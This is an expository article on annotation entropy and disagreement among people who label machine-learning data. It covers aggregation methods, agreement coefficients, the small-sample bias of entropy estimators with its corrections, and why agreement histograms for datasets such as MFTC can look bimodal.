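# Annotation entropy, subjectivity and polarised disagreement in labelled data

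## Labels from several people and what a majority vote discards

Annotation entropy measures how much people disagree when they label the same item. Researchers ask several people to label a comment, an image or a pair of chatbot responses, then compute a number from how the labels divide. The number is zero when everyone chose the same label and largest when the labels are spread evenly over the options. Researchers often read it as a sign of how subjective the task is. The measure is used mainly in machine learning, where a model learns to classify new items from examples that people have labelled. The usual practice there has been to reduce each item's labels to a single one before training.

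The simplest way to make a labelled dataset is to have one expert label every item. This works for small collections, but the labels carry any bias the expert has. Larger projects have tended to use two or three experts per item, followed by adjudication, in which someone settles their differences and records one "gold" label. Experts are expensive, so many projects have turned to crowdsourcing, which pays many people, mostly non-experts, small amounts to each label part of the data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) surveys these practices and notes that nearly all of them assume every item has one correct label.

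Given that assumption, researchers ask several people as a form of quality control. Any one of them may be careless or misread the instructions, and a second and third label help reveal the mistake. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, went further than most. To find out how common personal attacks are in Wikipedia's discussion pages, they had at least ten annotators judge each of 115,737 comments. Annotators first had to pass a ten-question test, and lost access to the task if their accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. Even so, most comments did not get a unanimous verdict.

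### One comment, ten annotators

Suppose ten people each judge whether a comment under a news article is offensive. Six say it is and four say it is not. A dataset can record this result in several ways.

| Form | The record for this comment | What it preserves | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Offensive | The most common choice | The size of the majority |
| Label distribution (a "soft label" when a model trains on it) | 0.6 offensive, 0.4 not offensive | The proportions | The number of annotators, and who chose what |
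| Individual labels without identity | Six records of "offensive", four of "not offensive" | The proportions and the number of annotators | Whether the same people differ on other items |
| Individual labels with identity | Annotator 1: offensive; annotator 2: not offensive; and so on | Each person's pattern across items | Anything about the person beyond the labels |
| Individual labels with identity and background | The same, with age, gender, politics or similar | Patterns across groups of people | The reason for each choice |

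A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether seven of ten annotators call it an attack or all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues thought that a comment all annotators called an attack was probably different in kind from one that 60% did, and they also trained models on the proportions, writing seven votes out of ten as [0.3, 0.7]. The choice of labels changes what a model's output means: a score of 0.6 is a forecast that 60% of annotators would object if the model was trained on proportions, but a 60% chance that most of them would if it was trained on majority labels.

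Proportions omit the number of annotators. A proportion of 0.6 could mean six people out of ten or three out of five, and five labels are much weaker evidence about what a wider population thinks. Proportions also don't show who disagreed. Suppose the same ten people read a second comment containing the same insult and again split 6 to 4. If the same four people dissent both times, they probably judge that insult differently from the others. If four other people dissent the second time, chance or inattention becomes a more plausible explanation. The label distributions are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires records that identify each annotator, even if only by a number.

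Different comments usually go to different annotators, which can make majority labels inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Most of the people who see one sentence may find a phrase in it hateful, while most of those who see another sentence with the same phrase do not. The dataset then labels the first sentence as hate speech and the second as harmless. A model trained on the majority labels has to learn from these contradictory examples, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

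Davani and colleagues describe the full data as a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator, in which most cells are empty. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 social media posts, 18 annotators supplied 86,529 labels, which fill about 17% of the table. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 people labelled for emotion, around 4% of the cells are filled. Knowing who gave each label is therefore informative, but any one item usually has labels from only three to five people.

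Anyone with the individual labels can calculate their distribution, and from that the majority label, but neither step can be reversed. The 2025 competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) had two tasks on the same four datasets, predicting an item's label distribution and predicting the label each annotator gave. At least two teams did the first task by predicting the individual labels and adding them up.

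Most dataset makers publish only the aggregated labels. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) examined what this omits. For eight labelling tasks, they compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the same items, using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators on a task about whether a text was positive. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label.

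Low agreement doesn't prove that a legitimate view was lost, because some of those annotators may have worked badly. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also compared social groups on the positivity task. White annotators agreed with the majority label more than Black annotators did, at 0.42 against 0.37 on average. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and they found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation. Majority voting discarded the views of many individuals in these data, but there is weaker evidence that it discarded those of particular groups.

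*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for safety judgements. It fits one rule-based model to each demographic group's labels and another to the overall majority labels. For several groups, it finds items that the group considered harmful but the majority model misses. A group's own rules added least for Gen Z, college-educated, female and white annotators. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the majority label already reflected their judgements fairly well.

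Publishing details about annotators can compromise their privacy, and Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing such details only where a project can do so responsibly.

### Disagreement as error and disagreement as information

Whether any of this counts as a loss depends on what the labels are for. In an older tradition, the comment either is or is not offensive, and the ten labels are imperfect readings of that fact. The best-known method in this tradition comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. Their procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority labels, and uses it to estimate how often each observer gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It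 then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to reliable observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

An invented example shows how far this can depart from a vote. Suppose "offensive" and "not offensive" are equally likely beforehand. If the six people who chose "offensive" are each right 60% of the time and the other four are each right 90% of the time, the odds in favour of "offensive" are (0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.1/0.9)⁴, or about 0.0017, so the method is 99.8% confident that the comment is not offensive. If all ten people are right 70% of the time, it is 84% confident that the comment is offensive. Neither figure matches the 6 to 4 split, nor should it, because the method estimates how sure one can be of a hidden fact, not the share of people who hold a view.

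This is a sensible way to treat a diagnosis. It also suits questions like whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, where Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, agrees that a single truth makes sense. It is less suitable when there may be no hidden fact to recover. Models of this family assume one true label per item and treat disagreement as noise around it, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus*. Many later versions allow for some items being harder than others, but they keep the single true label, so they still treat a minority who understood the comment and judged it differently as unreliable annotators.

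The rival tradition treats at least some disagreement as information. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, called the single correct truth an "antiquated ideal" and proposed that a crowd's labels show the range of reasonable interpretations. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, named this approach "data perspectivism". Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, whatever their cause. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that two views cannot both hold.

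Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation, and lists telling the two apart as an open problem. It is a serious problem for people who want to preserve disagreement. Although sympathetic to perspectivism, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that projects have long relied on agreement between annotators to catch spam and careless work. Projects that preserve disagreement need another check, such as a few control items so clear that no reasonable person could differ on them.

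How much annotators disagree depends partly on the question they are asked. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people), was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

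Röttger and colleagues conclude that neither kind of dataset is inherently better. A company that enforces a written content policy needs annotators who all apply that policy, so a 6 to 4 split means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs the annotators' own views, and a majority vote discards some of them. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers never decided which kind they wanted. The high agreement under the guidelines shows that people can apply a rule consistently, not that the rule is good.

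*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describes a field that still mostly tries to remove disagreement, by majority vote or by statistical methods like Dawid and Skene's. The paper openly favours the perspectivist side. It also reports that people increasingly check labels proposed by a machine and tend to confirm a plausible suggestion rather than make the effort to dispute it, which should worry both sides. If ten annotators all see the same suggestion, their agreement partly reflects the machine's influence.

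### What follows once the labels are kept

Someone who keeps all the labels has to decide what their disagreement means, and entropy is of limited help because it measures only how evenly the labels are split. If ten people split 6 to 4 between two options, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. It would be the same if the ten people held firmly different views, if the question was vague, or if four of them had clicked too fast.

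*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used entropy to compare three datasets and described one of them, a collection of tweets labelled for moral content, as "highly polarized" because it divided into tweets with very high agreement and tweets with very low agreement. A better name for this is bimodal agreement, because "polarised" also describes a single item on which people form opposed camps. For example, four annotators in the LeWiDi competition scored how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average of 1.25 suggests that the questions are weak paraphrases, a judgement none of the annotators made. A dataset can show bimodal agreement without containing any item like this, so bimodal agreement needs a separate explanation.

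The practical question is when a model learns more from individual labels than from an aggregated one. Wulczyn and colleagues found an early hint that training on majority labels can make a model worse at predicting those same labels. Their best model ranked comments slightly better against the majority label when trained on the proportion of annotators who chose each label (96.6 versus 95.9, where 100 is perfect), and proportions also helped the other three model designs they tried. These proportions, known as soft labels, don't record who gave each label, so the result doesn't show whether that information would help.

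Experiments on this question often report macro F1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it predicts that label) and recall (the share of items with that label that it finds). Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the model's predicted distribution of labels is from the annotators'. It is the average of each distribution's divergence from the midpoint between the two. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

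Van der Meer and colleagues compute macro F1 against the majority label and the divergence from the label distribution, and the two scores can easily disagree. For the comment with the 6 to 4 split, a model that predicts 0.6 for "offensive" and a model that predicts 0.95 both get the majority label right and earn the same credit under F1, but their divergences are 0 and about 0.14. When Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets, the methods' ranking depended heavily on which kind of score they used.

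## The entropy of an item's labels, and how few labels distort it

The entropy of an item's labels is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the item's annotators who chose a label and the sum runs over all labels. A label that nobody chose adds nothing. Entropy is an average over annotators in which each choice counts for −log₂ p bits, which is small for a popular label and large for a rare one. If nine of ten people call a comment harmless and one calls it offensive, each of the nine counts for 0.15 bits and the tenth for 3.32, so the average is 0.469 bits.

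| Labels from ten annotators | Entropy in bits | Entropy divided by its maximum | Pairs of annotators who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 45 |
| 9–1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 9 of 45 |
| 6–4 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 24 of 45 |
| 5–5 | 1 | 1 | 25 of 45 |
| 4–3–3 (three options) | 1.571 | 0.991 | 33 of 45 |

The first dissenting vote raises an item's entropy more than any later one. Going from 10–0 to 9–1 adds 0.47 bits, but 6–4 to 5–5 adds only 0.03. A modest majority and a tie therefore have nearly the same entropy, while one careless label on an otherwise unanimous item moves it almost halfway to the maximum of 1 bit.

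With three or more options, very different splits can have the same entropy. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) takes examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A 25–49–26 split has an entropy of 1.510 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585. An 80–13–7 split has an entropy of 0.909 bits, about the same as a two-way split of 68–32. Its majority is much larger, but dividing the minority between two labels adds entropy.

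### Scales of different lengths

With K options, the maximum entropy is log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two options, 1.585 for three and 2.322 for five. Entropy is commonly divided by this maximum to put items with different numbers of options on the same scale, from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) uses this normalised entropy, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plot datasets with three, five and ten options side by side.

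Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 on every scale, but the values in between aren't comparable across scales. Suppose half the annotators choose one label and half choose another. The normalised entropy is 1 if those were the only two options, 0.63 if there was a third that nobody chose, 0.43 on a five-point scale and 0.21 on a list of 28 emotions. Unused options lower the value even though the disagreement is the same. Without normalisation, all four items would score 1 bit, but a finer scale can still create disagreement. Two people who would both have answered "offensive" may choose 4 and 5 on a five-point scale.

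The number of annotators also limits the entropy. Three people can choose at most three different labels, so the entropy of their labels can't exceed 1.585 bits. On the list of 28 emotions, the normalised value therefore can't exceed 0.33, however much the wider population disagrees.

### Pairs of annotators and agreement coefficients

A simpler measure is the chance that two annotators of the same item disagree. Klugmann and Kondermann start from 1 − Σp², the probability that two independent draws from the label distribution differ. For ten annotators split 6–4, this is 0.48. Its maximum, (K − 1)/K, also depends on the number of options, K. With n annotators, 1 − Σp² includes draws of the same person twice. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes them and gives 0.533, or 24 disagreeing pairs out of 45.

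Entropy and pairwise disagreement rank items in the same order when there are two possible labels, but can rank them differently when there are more, because entropy gives rare labels more weight. An item with an 80–13–7 split has almost the same entropy as one with a 68–32 split, but two annotators disagree 34% of the time on the first and 44% on the second.

Pairwise disagreement also links entropy to the coefficients that dataset papers usually report. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives Fleiss's kappa as (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ). P is the share of agreeing pairs for each item, averaged over the dataset. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all the labels in the dataset and adding up the squares.

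Two datasets with the same entropy can have very different kappas because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose ten people label each comment in two datasets and every comment splits 9–1, so every item has an entropy of 0.469 bits and P is 0.8. In one dataset, the majority says "offensive" for half of the comments and "not offensive" for the rest. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. In the other, the majority always says "not offensive", so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Annotators disagree equally often in both datasets, but in the second their dissent doesn't help distinguish one comment from another. A low kappa can therefore come from a lack of variety among the items. James notes that some researchers also report Gwet's AC1 when one label dominates, because its estimate of chance agreement is more stable.

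Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa assumes that every item has the same number of labels, while alpha allows the number to vary. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives a version for two labels, in which an item with m annotators, of whom a chose one label and b the other, contributes 2ab/(m − 1), and m can differ between items. Dₒ is the sum of these contributions divided by N, the total number of labels in the dataset. If A and B are the two labels' totals across the dataset, Dₑ is 2AB/(N(N − 1)). For the two imaginary datasets, alpha is 0.60 and −0.11, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5, which neither entropy nor Fleiss's kappa can do.

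### The item, the mean and the histogram

Entropy describes a single item, whereas kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset. Researchers often average the items' entropies into one figure for the dataset, which discards much of the information. The mean is 0.5 bits if half of the items split 10–0 and half split 5–5, and it is 0.47 bits if every item splits 9–1. These means are nearly equal, but a histogram of the items' entropies separates the two cases. Such a histogram also shows the bimodal agreement that van der Meer and colleagues noticed in the moral tweets.

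Data from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) show how poorly mean entropy can describe individual items. Five people judged whether a sentence followed from a photo's caption, and later whether it followed from the photo itself. For captions, the mean entropy across 225 items was 0.47 bits, and the standard deviation was just as large. No item was close to the mean, because five people choosing among three labels can produce only 0, 0.72, 0.97, 1.37 or 1.52 bits. This restriction alone leaves gaps in a histogram.

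Mean entropy also depends on how researchers chose the items. ChaosNLI contains only items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed, so it leaves out the easy cases. Singh and colleagues built one of their image datasets by taking up to 200 images from each of ten bands of entropy, so its mean entropy reflects that sampling and is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary photos.

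### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends only on the share of annotators who chose each rating, not on how far apart the ratings are. If half the annotators rate a comment 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if they had split evenly between 3 and 4. Measures such as nDFU, which scores how strongly the ratings form a second peak, account for the order of the scale.

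Entropy also doesn't depend on which label people chose. On 27 of Riedler and colleagues' 225 items, all five people agreed on one label for the caption and a different one for the photo, so the entropy was zero both times. On another 22 items, the labels changed between caption and photo but the entropy stayed the same.

Entropy also doesn't record who gave each label, why they chose it, or how confident they were. Riedler and colleagues asked annotators to explain every label in writing, and compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, the annotator had kept the same label for a different reason. Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was only a little lower when they disagreed, at 4.67 for items that split 3–2 compared with 5.39 for unanimous caption items.

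Some tasks let annotators answer "can't tell". Entropy counts this answer as one more label, so an item that nobody could judge scores zero, as if it were perfectly clear. Klugmann and Kondermann propose a measure that gives such an item the maximum score of 1. The measure is 1 − Σq²/(1 − c), where c is the share of annotators who chose "can't tell" and the sum is over the shares q who chose each of the other labels.

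These omissions weaken the inference from high entropy to "this task is subjective". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out a circularity in that inference. Researchers take variation in the labels as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's presumed subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is genuine and how much is error. Entropy can't resolve this circularity, because it is computed from the same variation.

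### Why a few labels understate disagreement

The aim is usually to learn how a wider population would label the item, and the three or four annotators are a small sample of that population. The plug-in estimate, which puts their observed label shares straight into the entropy formula, is then too low on average.

Suppose 80% of the population would choose one label and 20% another. The true entropy is 0.722 bits. Four randomly chosen annotators can produce these results:

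| Labels from four annotators | Probability | Plug-in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 41.1% | 0 |
| 3–1 | 43.5% | 0.811 |
| 2–2 | 15.4% | 1 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.507 bits, 30% below the true value. In 41% of cases the four annotators agree and the item looks clear, although a fifth of the population would disagree with the majority. The overestimates from 3–1 and 2–2 splits are too small to make up for this.

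Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the error always goes in this direction. Write p for a label's true share and p̂ for its observed share. The plug-in estimate then splits into two parts:

H(p̂) = −Σ p̂ log₂ p − Σ p̂ log₂(p̂/p)

The plug-in estimate of entropy, −Σ p̂ log₂ p̂, equals −Σ p̂ log₂ p minus Σ p̂ log₂(p̂/p), where p̂ is a label's observed share and p is its true share. The first term averages to the true entropy because observed shares are correct on average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed shares are from the true ones. It is zero when they match exactly and positive otherwise, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average unless the whole population would choose the same label.

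The same split gives the approximate size of the shortfall. When the observed shares are close to the true ones, the divergence is roughly Σ (p̂ − p)²/(2p ln 2) bits. With n annotators, the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so each label contributes (1 − p)/(2n ln 2). Over K labels the true shares add up to 1, and the bias comes to about

−(K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits.

For two possible labels and four annotators, the formula gives a bias of −0.18 bits, while the actual bias is −0.215. The approximation improves as n grows. In the DICES dataset, where people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe, van der Meer and colleagues had about 73 labels per item and three possible answers. The bias there is about −0.02 bits, which is negligible for most purposes. Their hate-speech data had only 3.35 labels per item on a five-point scale. The formula gives −0.86 bits for those data, but it is so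 rough with this few labels that the figure shows only that the bias is large.

The bias appears in real data. Removing one of the five labels at random from each of Riedler and colleagues' items lowers the mean entropy from 0.468 to 0.430 bits for captions and from 0.538 to 0.495 bits for photos. Van der Meer and colleagues saw the reverse as they gradually revealed the labels in DICES. With roughly 13 randomly chosen labels per item, 27% of the items were in the same entropy band (low, medium or high) as with the full set of labels. That share rose to 64% late in training.

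Labelling more items doesn't remove the bias. It averages out the random error in individual items' entropy estimates, but each estimate is still too low on average, so the mean is too low as well. A narrow confidence interval around that mean can therefore be misleading. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related measure in neural networks, although there the plug-in estimate is too high. The estimate varied least between runs when the data were sparsest and the bias was largest.

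The bias distorts comparisons between datasets most. Singh and colleagues report almost the same mean entropy for ChaosNLI (0.59) and for POPQUORN, a set of texts rated for politeness (0.62). ChaosNLI has 100 annotators per item and three options, so its bias is about 0.01 bits. POPQUORN has 6.7 annotators per item and five options, for which the formula gives 0.43 bits. People probably disagree more about politeness than these similar means suggest.

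The number of annotators needed depends on the purpose. In *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), estimates of nDFU improve little beyond 20 annotators. Training a model to rank items by disagreement takes about 20 to 50, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), which examines samples of 3 to 100.

### Correcting the estimate

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the approximate bias. In the example with four annotators it adds 0.18 bits, which raises the average estimate from 0.507 to 0.687, close to the true 0.722. But it gives odd results for individual items, such as 0.18 bits for a unanimous item and 1.18 bits for a 2–2 split, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two options. If every item has the same number of annotators and options, the correction adds the same amount to each and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

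The Miller–Madow correction is unreliable when there are many options and few annotators. For 28 emotions and three annotators it would add 6.5 bits, although the maximum entropy is only 4.8. Some versions avoid this by counting only the labels that appeared in the sample, but their correction is often too small. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tested several estimators on seven equally likely labels with three annotators, where the true entropy is 2.81 bits. On average, the plug-in estimate was too low by 1.50 bits and the Miller–Madow estimate by 1.12 bits.

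The jackknife estimates the bias from the data and corrects for it. It multiplies the ordinary estimate by n, the item's number of labels, then subtracts n − 1 times the average estimate with one label left out. For Riedler and colleagues' items, this raises the mean entropy by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.62 bits for captions and from 0.54 to 0.71 bits for photos.

Bayesian methods start with a prior, an assumption about which label distributions are plausible before anyone has labelled the item. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary labels to every option. In an example from Klugmann and Kondermann, twelve annotators split 10–1–1 across three options. The plug-in estimate of the normalised entropy is 0.52, while the expected value with one imaginary label per option is 0.64.

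The weakness of this approach is that the number of imaginary labels can determine the entropy estimate. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that when there are many options, fixing that number almost fixes the entropy before any data arrive. With 1,000 options, the entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 10 bits, but for any fixed number of imaginary labels, its prior standard deviation is at most about 0.6 bits. Their solution, known as NSB after their initials, averages over many Dirichlet priors, weighted so that all levels of entropy are about equally likely beforehand. Priors that fit the data better then get more weight. In their tests with 1,000 options, the error fell to about 10% with as few as 30 samples.

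NSB has much less information to use when an item has only three labels, because it infers entropy largely from how often samples coincide, and three annotators form only three pairs. On Inoshita's seven equally likely labels, its estimate was still 0.79 bits too low. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another estimator for small samples, found that NSB performed well in some well-sampled cases but was unreliable in under-sampled ones. Arora and colleagues compared six estimators and found that none was best overall. In the simulation closest to ordinary annotation, with five options and ten samples, Miller–Madow had the smallest errors.

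The choice of entropy estimator can affect a study's conclusions. Arora and colleagues repeated an analysis of whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives that describe it. Replacing the plug-in estimate with NSB nearly halved the measured association, though it remained statistically significant in five of seven languages.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the rest of the dataset. Three labels give little information about one post, but tens of thousands of such posts together show how often annotators agree and which labels they tend to confuse. Inoshita's version combines several Dirichlet priors, because a single one can't represent a mixture of clear and contested items. It starts with one prior for near-unanimous items in each category and one for items that split widely. Each item's labels determine how much weight each prior receives. An item's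 estimated entropy therefore depends on other items too, which pulls the estimate for an unusual post towards the typical pattern.

Anyone who only wants to compare average disagreement can avoid most of this distortion by using pairwise disagreement. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1) removes its bias exactly, even for very small samples. In the example with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, two people disagree with probability 0.32, and the corrected estimate from four annotators also averages 0.32.

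### How much of a classifier's error is unavoidable

Inoshita's study shows why it matters when these estimators disagree. Developers of emotion classifiers want to know whether the remaining errors come from weak models or from posts that annotators label differently. Inoshita examined this mainly with GoEmotions, whose 57,828 Reddit posts have an average of 3.41 annotators each. He grouped its 28 labels into seven categories, and separately into four.

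The test is to predict the label of a randomly chosen annotator. A classifier does best by naming the most popular label, but it is wrong whenever the annotator chose a different one. If the population splits 6–4 on a post, the lowest possible error rate for that post is 0.4. The average of these minimums over all posts is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve from the text alone.

With few annotators, the plug-in estimate of this floor is too low, for much the same reason that the plug-in estimate of entropy is. If three annotators happen to agree, the estimated minority share is zero. The plug-in floor was 0.258 for the seven categories and 0.227 for the four, while the NSB floor was 0.391 and 0.328. The estimates of mean entropy were even further apart, at 0.713 bits for plug-in, 1.327 for empirical Bayes and 1.393 for NSB. On these figures, the usual plug-in estimate misses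 nearly half of the disagreement.

The study's main classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, had an error rate of 0.388 on the seven categories. That leaves no room for improvement if the NSB floor is right, but plenty if the plug-in floor is right.

Inoshita divided each post's annotators into two groups so that the same labels would not both set the floor and score the classifier. The unavoidable share of the error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and the treatment of careless labels. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the floor is too high or the comparison faulty, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

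Inoshita simulated 100 datasets with a known floor of 0.261, each containing 2,000 items with three labels each. The plug-in estimate was 0.072 too low on average and NSB was 0.064 too high, and neither method's 95% confidence interval contained the true value in any dataset. Empirical Bayes was almost exactly right on average, though its intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time. The test favoured empirical Bayes because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the method assumes. The safer result is that the true value always lay between the plug-in and NSB estimates.

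Inoshita therefore firmly claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. He takes the low plug-in estimate and lowers it further by removing an estimated share of careless labels. This gives a floor of 0.150 for the seven categories, or 38.6% of the classifier's error. The lowest result across different settings and ways of dividing the annotators was 33.75%, for the four categories. The correction for careless labels probably removes too much, which makes the claim more cautious. In a simulation with realistic numbers of annotators, the estimated rate of careless labelling was 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212.

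The 33% is specific to this classifier. A worse classifier makes more avoidable errors, so unavoidable errors are a smaller share of its total. The share was 28.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model that made more errors on this task. The floor of 0.150 is more useful to apply to other models.

The gap between estimators was narrower on binary tasks with about five annotators per item. Estimates of the floor ranged from 0.173 to 0.212 for offensiveness and from 0.206 to 0.261 for irony. Irony looked clearly harder to predict until Inoshita removed careless labels, after which the two floors were almost identical, at 0.137 and 0.139. This suggests that much of the extra disagreement about irony was noise.

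"Irreducible" here means irreducible for a model that sees only the text and must predict the answer of an unknown annotator from the same population. Inoshita notes that a model with information beyond the text could do better without contradicting the result. For example, if the same people consistently read sarcasm as anger, a model that knows who is labelling can predict some of the disagreement that counts as irreducible here.

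## Why agreement across a dataset can look bimodal

The moral tweets that van der Meer and colleagues called "highly polarized" come from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC). The other two datasets they compared, DICES and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), mostly had medium entropy.

| Dataset | Task | Label scale | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Is the chatbot's reply safe? | Yes, no, unsure | 990 | 172 | 72.8 |
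| MFTC | Does the tweet express care, loyalty or betrayal? (three separate tasks) | Present, absent | 8,434 for care, 3,288 for loyalty, 12,546 for betrayal | 23 | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| MHS | How dehumanising, disrespectful or genocidal is the comment? (three separate tasks) | Five points | 17,282 | 7,807 | 3.35 |

The datasets differ in topic, number of options and number of labels per item, and the last two affect the shape of an entropy histogram. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the shape, because it multiplies every score by the same number. In the first version of their paper, van der Meer and colleagues describe the scores as normalised and put most DICES and MHS items between 0.15 and 0.85.

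### A real mixture of clear and contested tweets

MFTC may simply contain two kinds of tweet, which is plausible given how Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) chose them. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, they collected tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. For each topic, they scored how closely a tweet's wording matched each of ten moral categories. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets in every category and added 500 whose scores were close to zero.

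A tweet chosen for its language about purity is usually easy to mark "absent" for betrayal. A tweet full of words about loyalty and treachery is harder to label, because it may use those words without expressing a moral view. Hoover and colleagues regard such judgements as ultimately subjective, and encouraged annotators not to neglect their own judgement for the sake of agreement. Annotators are therefore likely to agree on some tweets and disagree on others.

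The histogram is weak evidence for this, however, because a dataset of equally contested tweets could produce a similar one.

### The few values that entropy can take

By Hoover and colleagues' count, about 62% of the tweets have three annotators, 22% have four and 15% have five. With only two options, "present" and "absent", the entropy of a tweet's labels can take very few values:

| Annotators | Possible entropies in bits |
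|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0.918 |
| 4 | 0, 0.811, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0.722, 0.971 |

No tweet with three to five annotators can score between 0 and 0.72, whatever the wider population thinks of it. The arithmetic therefore guarantees the empty middle of the histogram, and only the heights of the bars can provide information about the tweets.

Suppose every tweet has the same 80/20 split in the population as in the earlier example. With four annotators, 41% of the tweets score zero and 59% score 0.811 or 1. With three annotators, 52% score zero and 48% score 0.918. Someone looking at either histogram could easily conclude that about half of the tweets are clear and half are contested, although all are equally contested. No tweet scores the true value of 0.722 bits. This distortion of the histogram's shape is a separate problem from the downward bias of the average.

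More annotators would fill the gap, but the histogram could still be concentrated at high entropy. Entropy hardly changes near an even split, so items with quite different splits can have similar entropies. If the true share of "present" labels were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, about 40% of them would have an entropy above 0.88 bits, and only about 3% would have an entropy below 0.12 bits. If such a dataset also contained some unanimous items, its histogram would have a peak at each end, even without a distinct group of contested items.

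### How the label scale produces medium scores

MHS has even fewer labels per item than MFTC, but the effect doesn't show because MHS uses a five-point scale. Three labels on that scale have an entropy of 0, 0.918 or 1.585 bits, which normalises to 0, 0.40 or 0.68. Both non-zero values lie between 0.15 and 0.85, so any comment with three labels counts as medium unless all three people agree. A 2–1 split has a normalised entropy of 0.40 in MHS, compared with 0.92 in MFTC.

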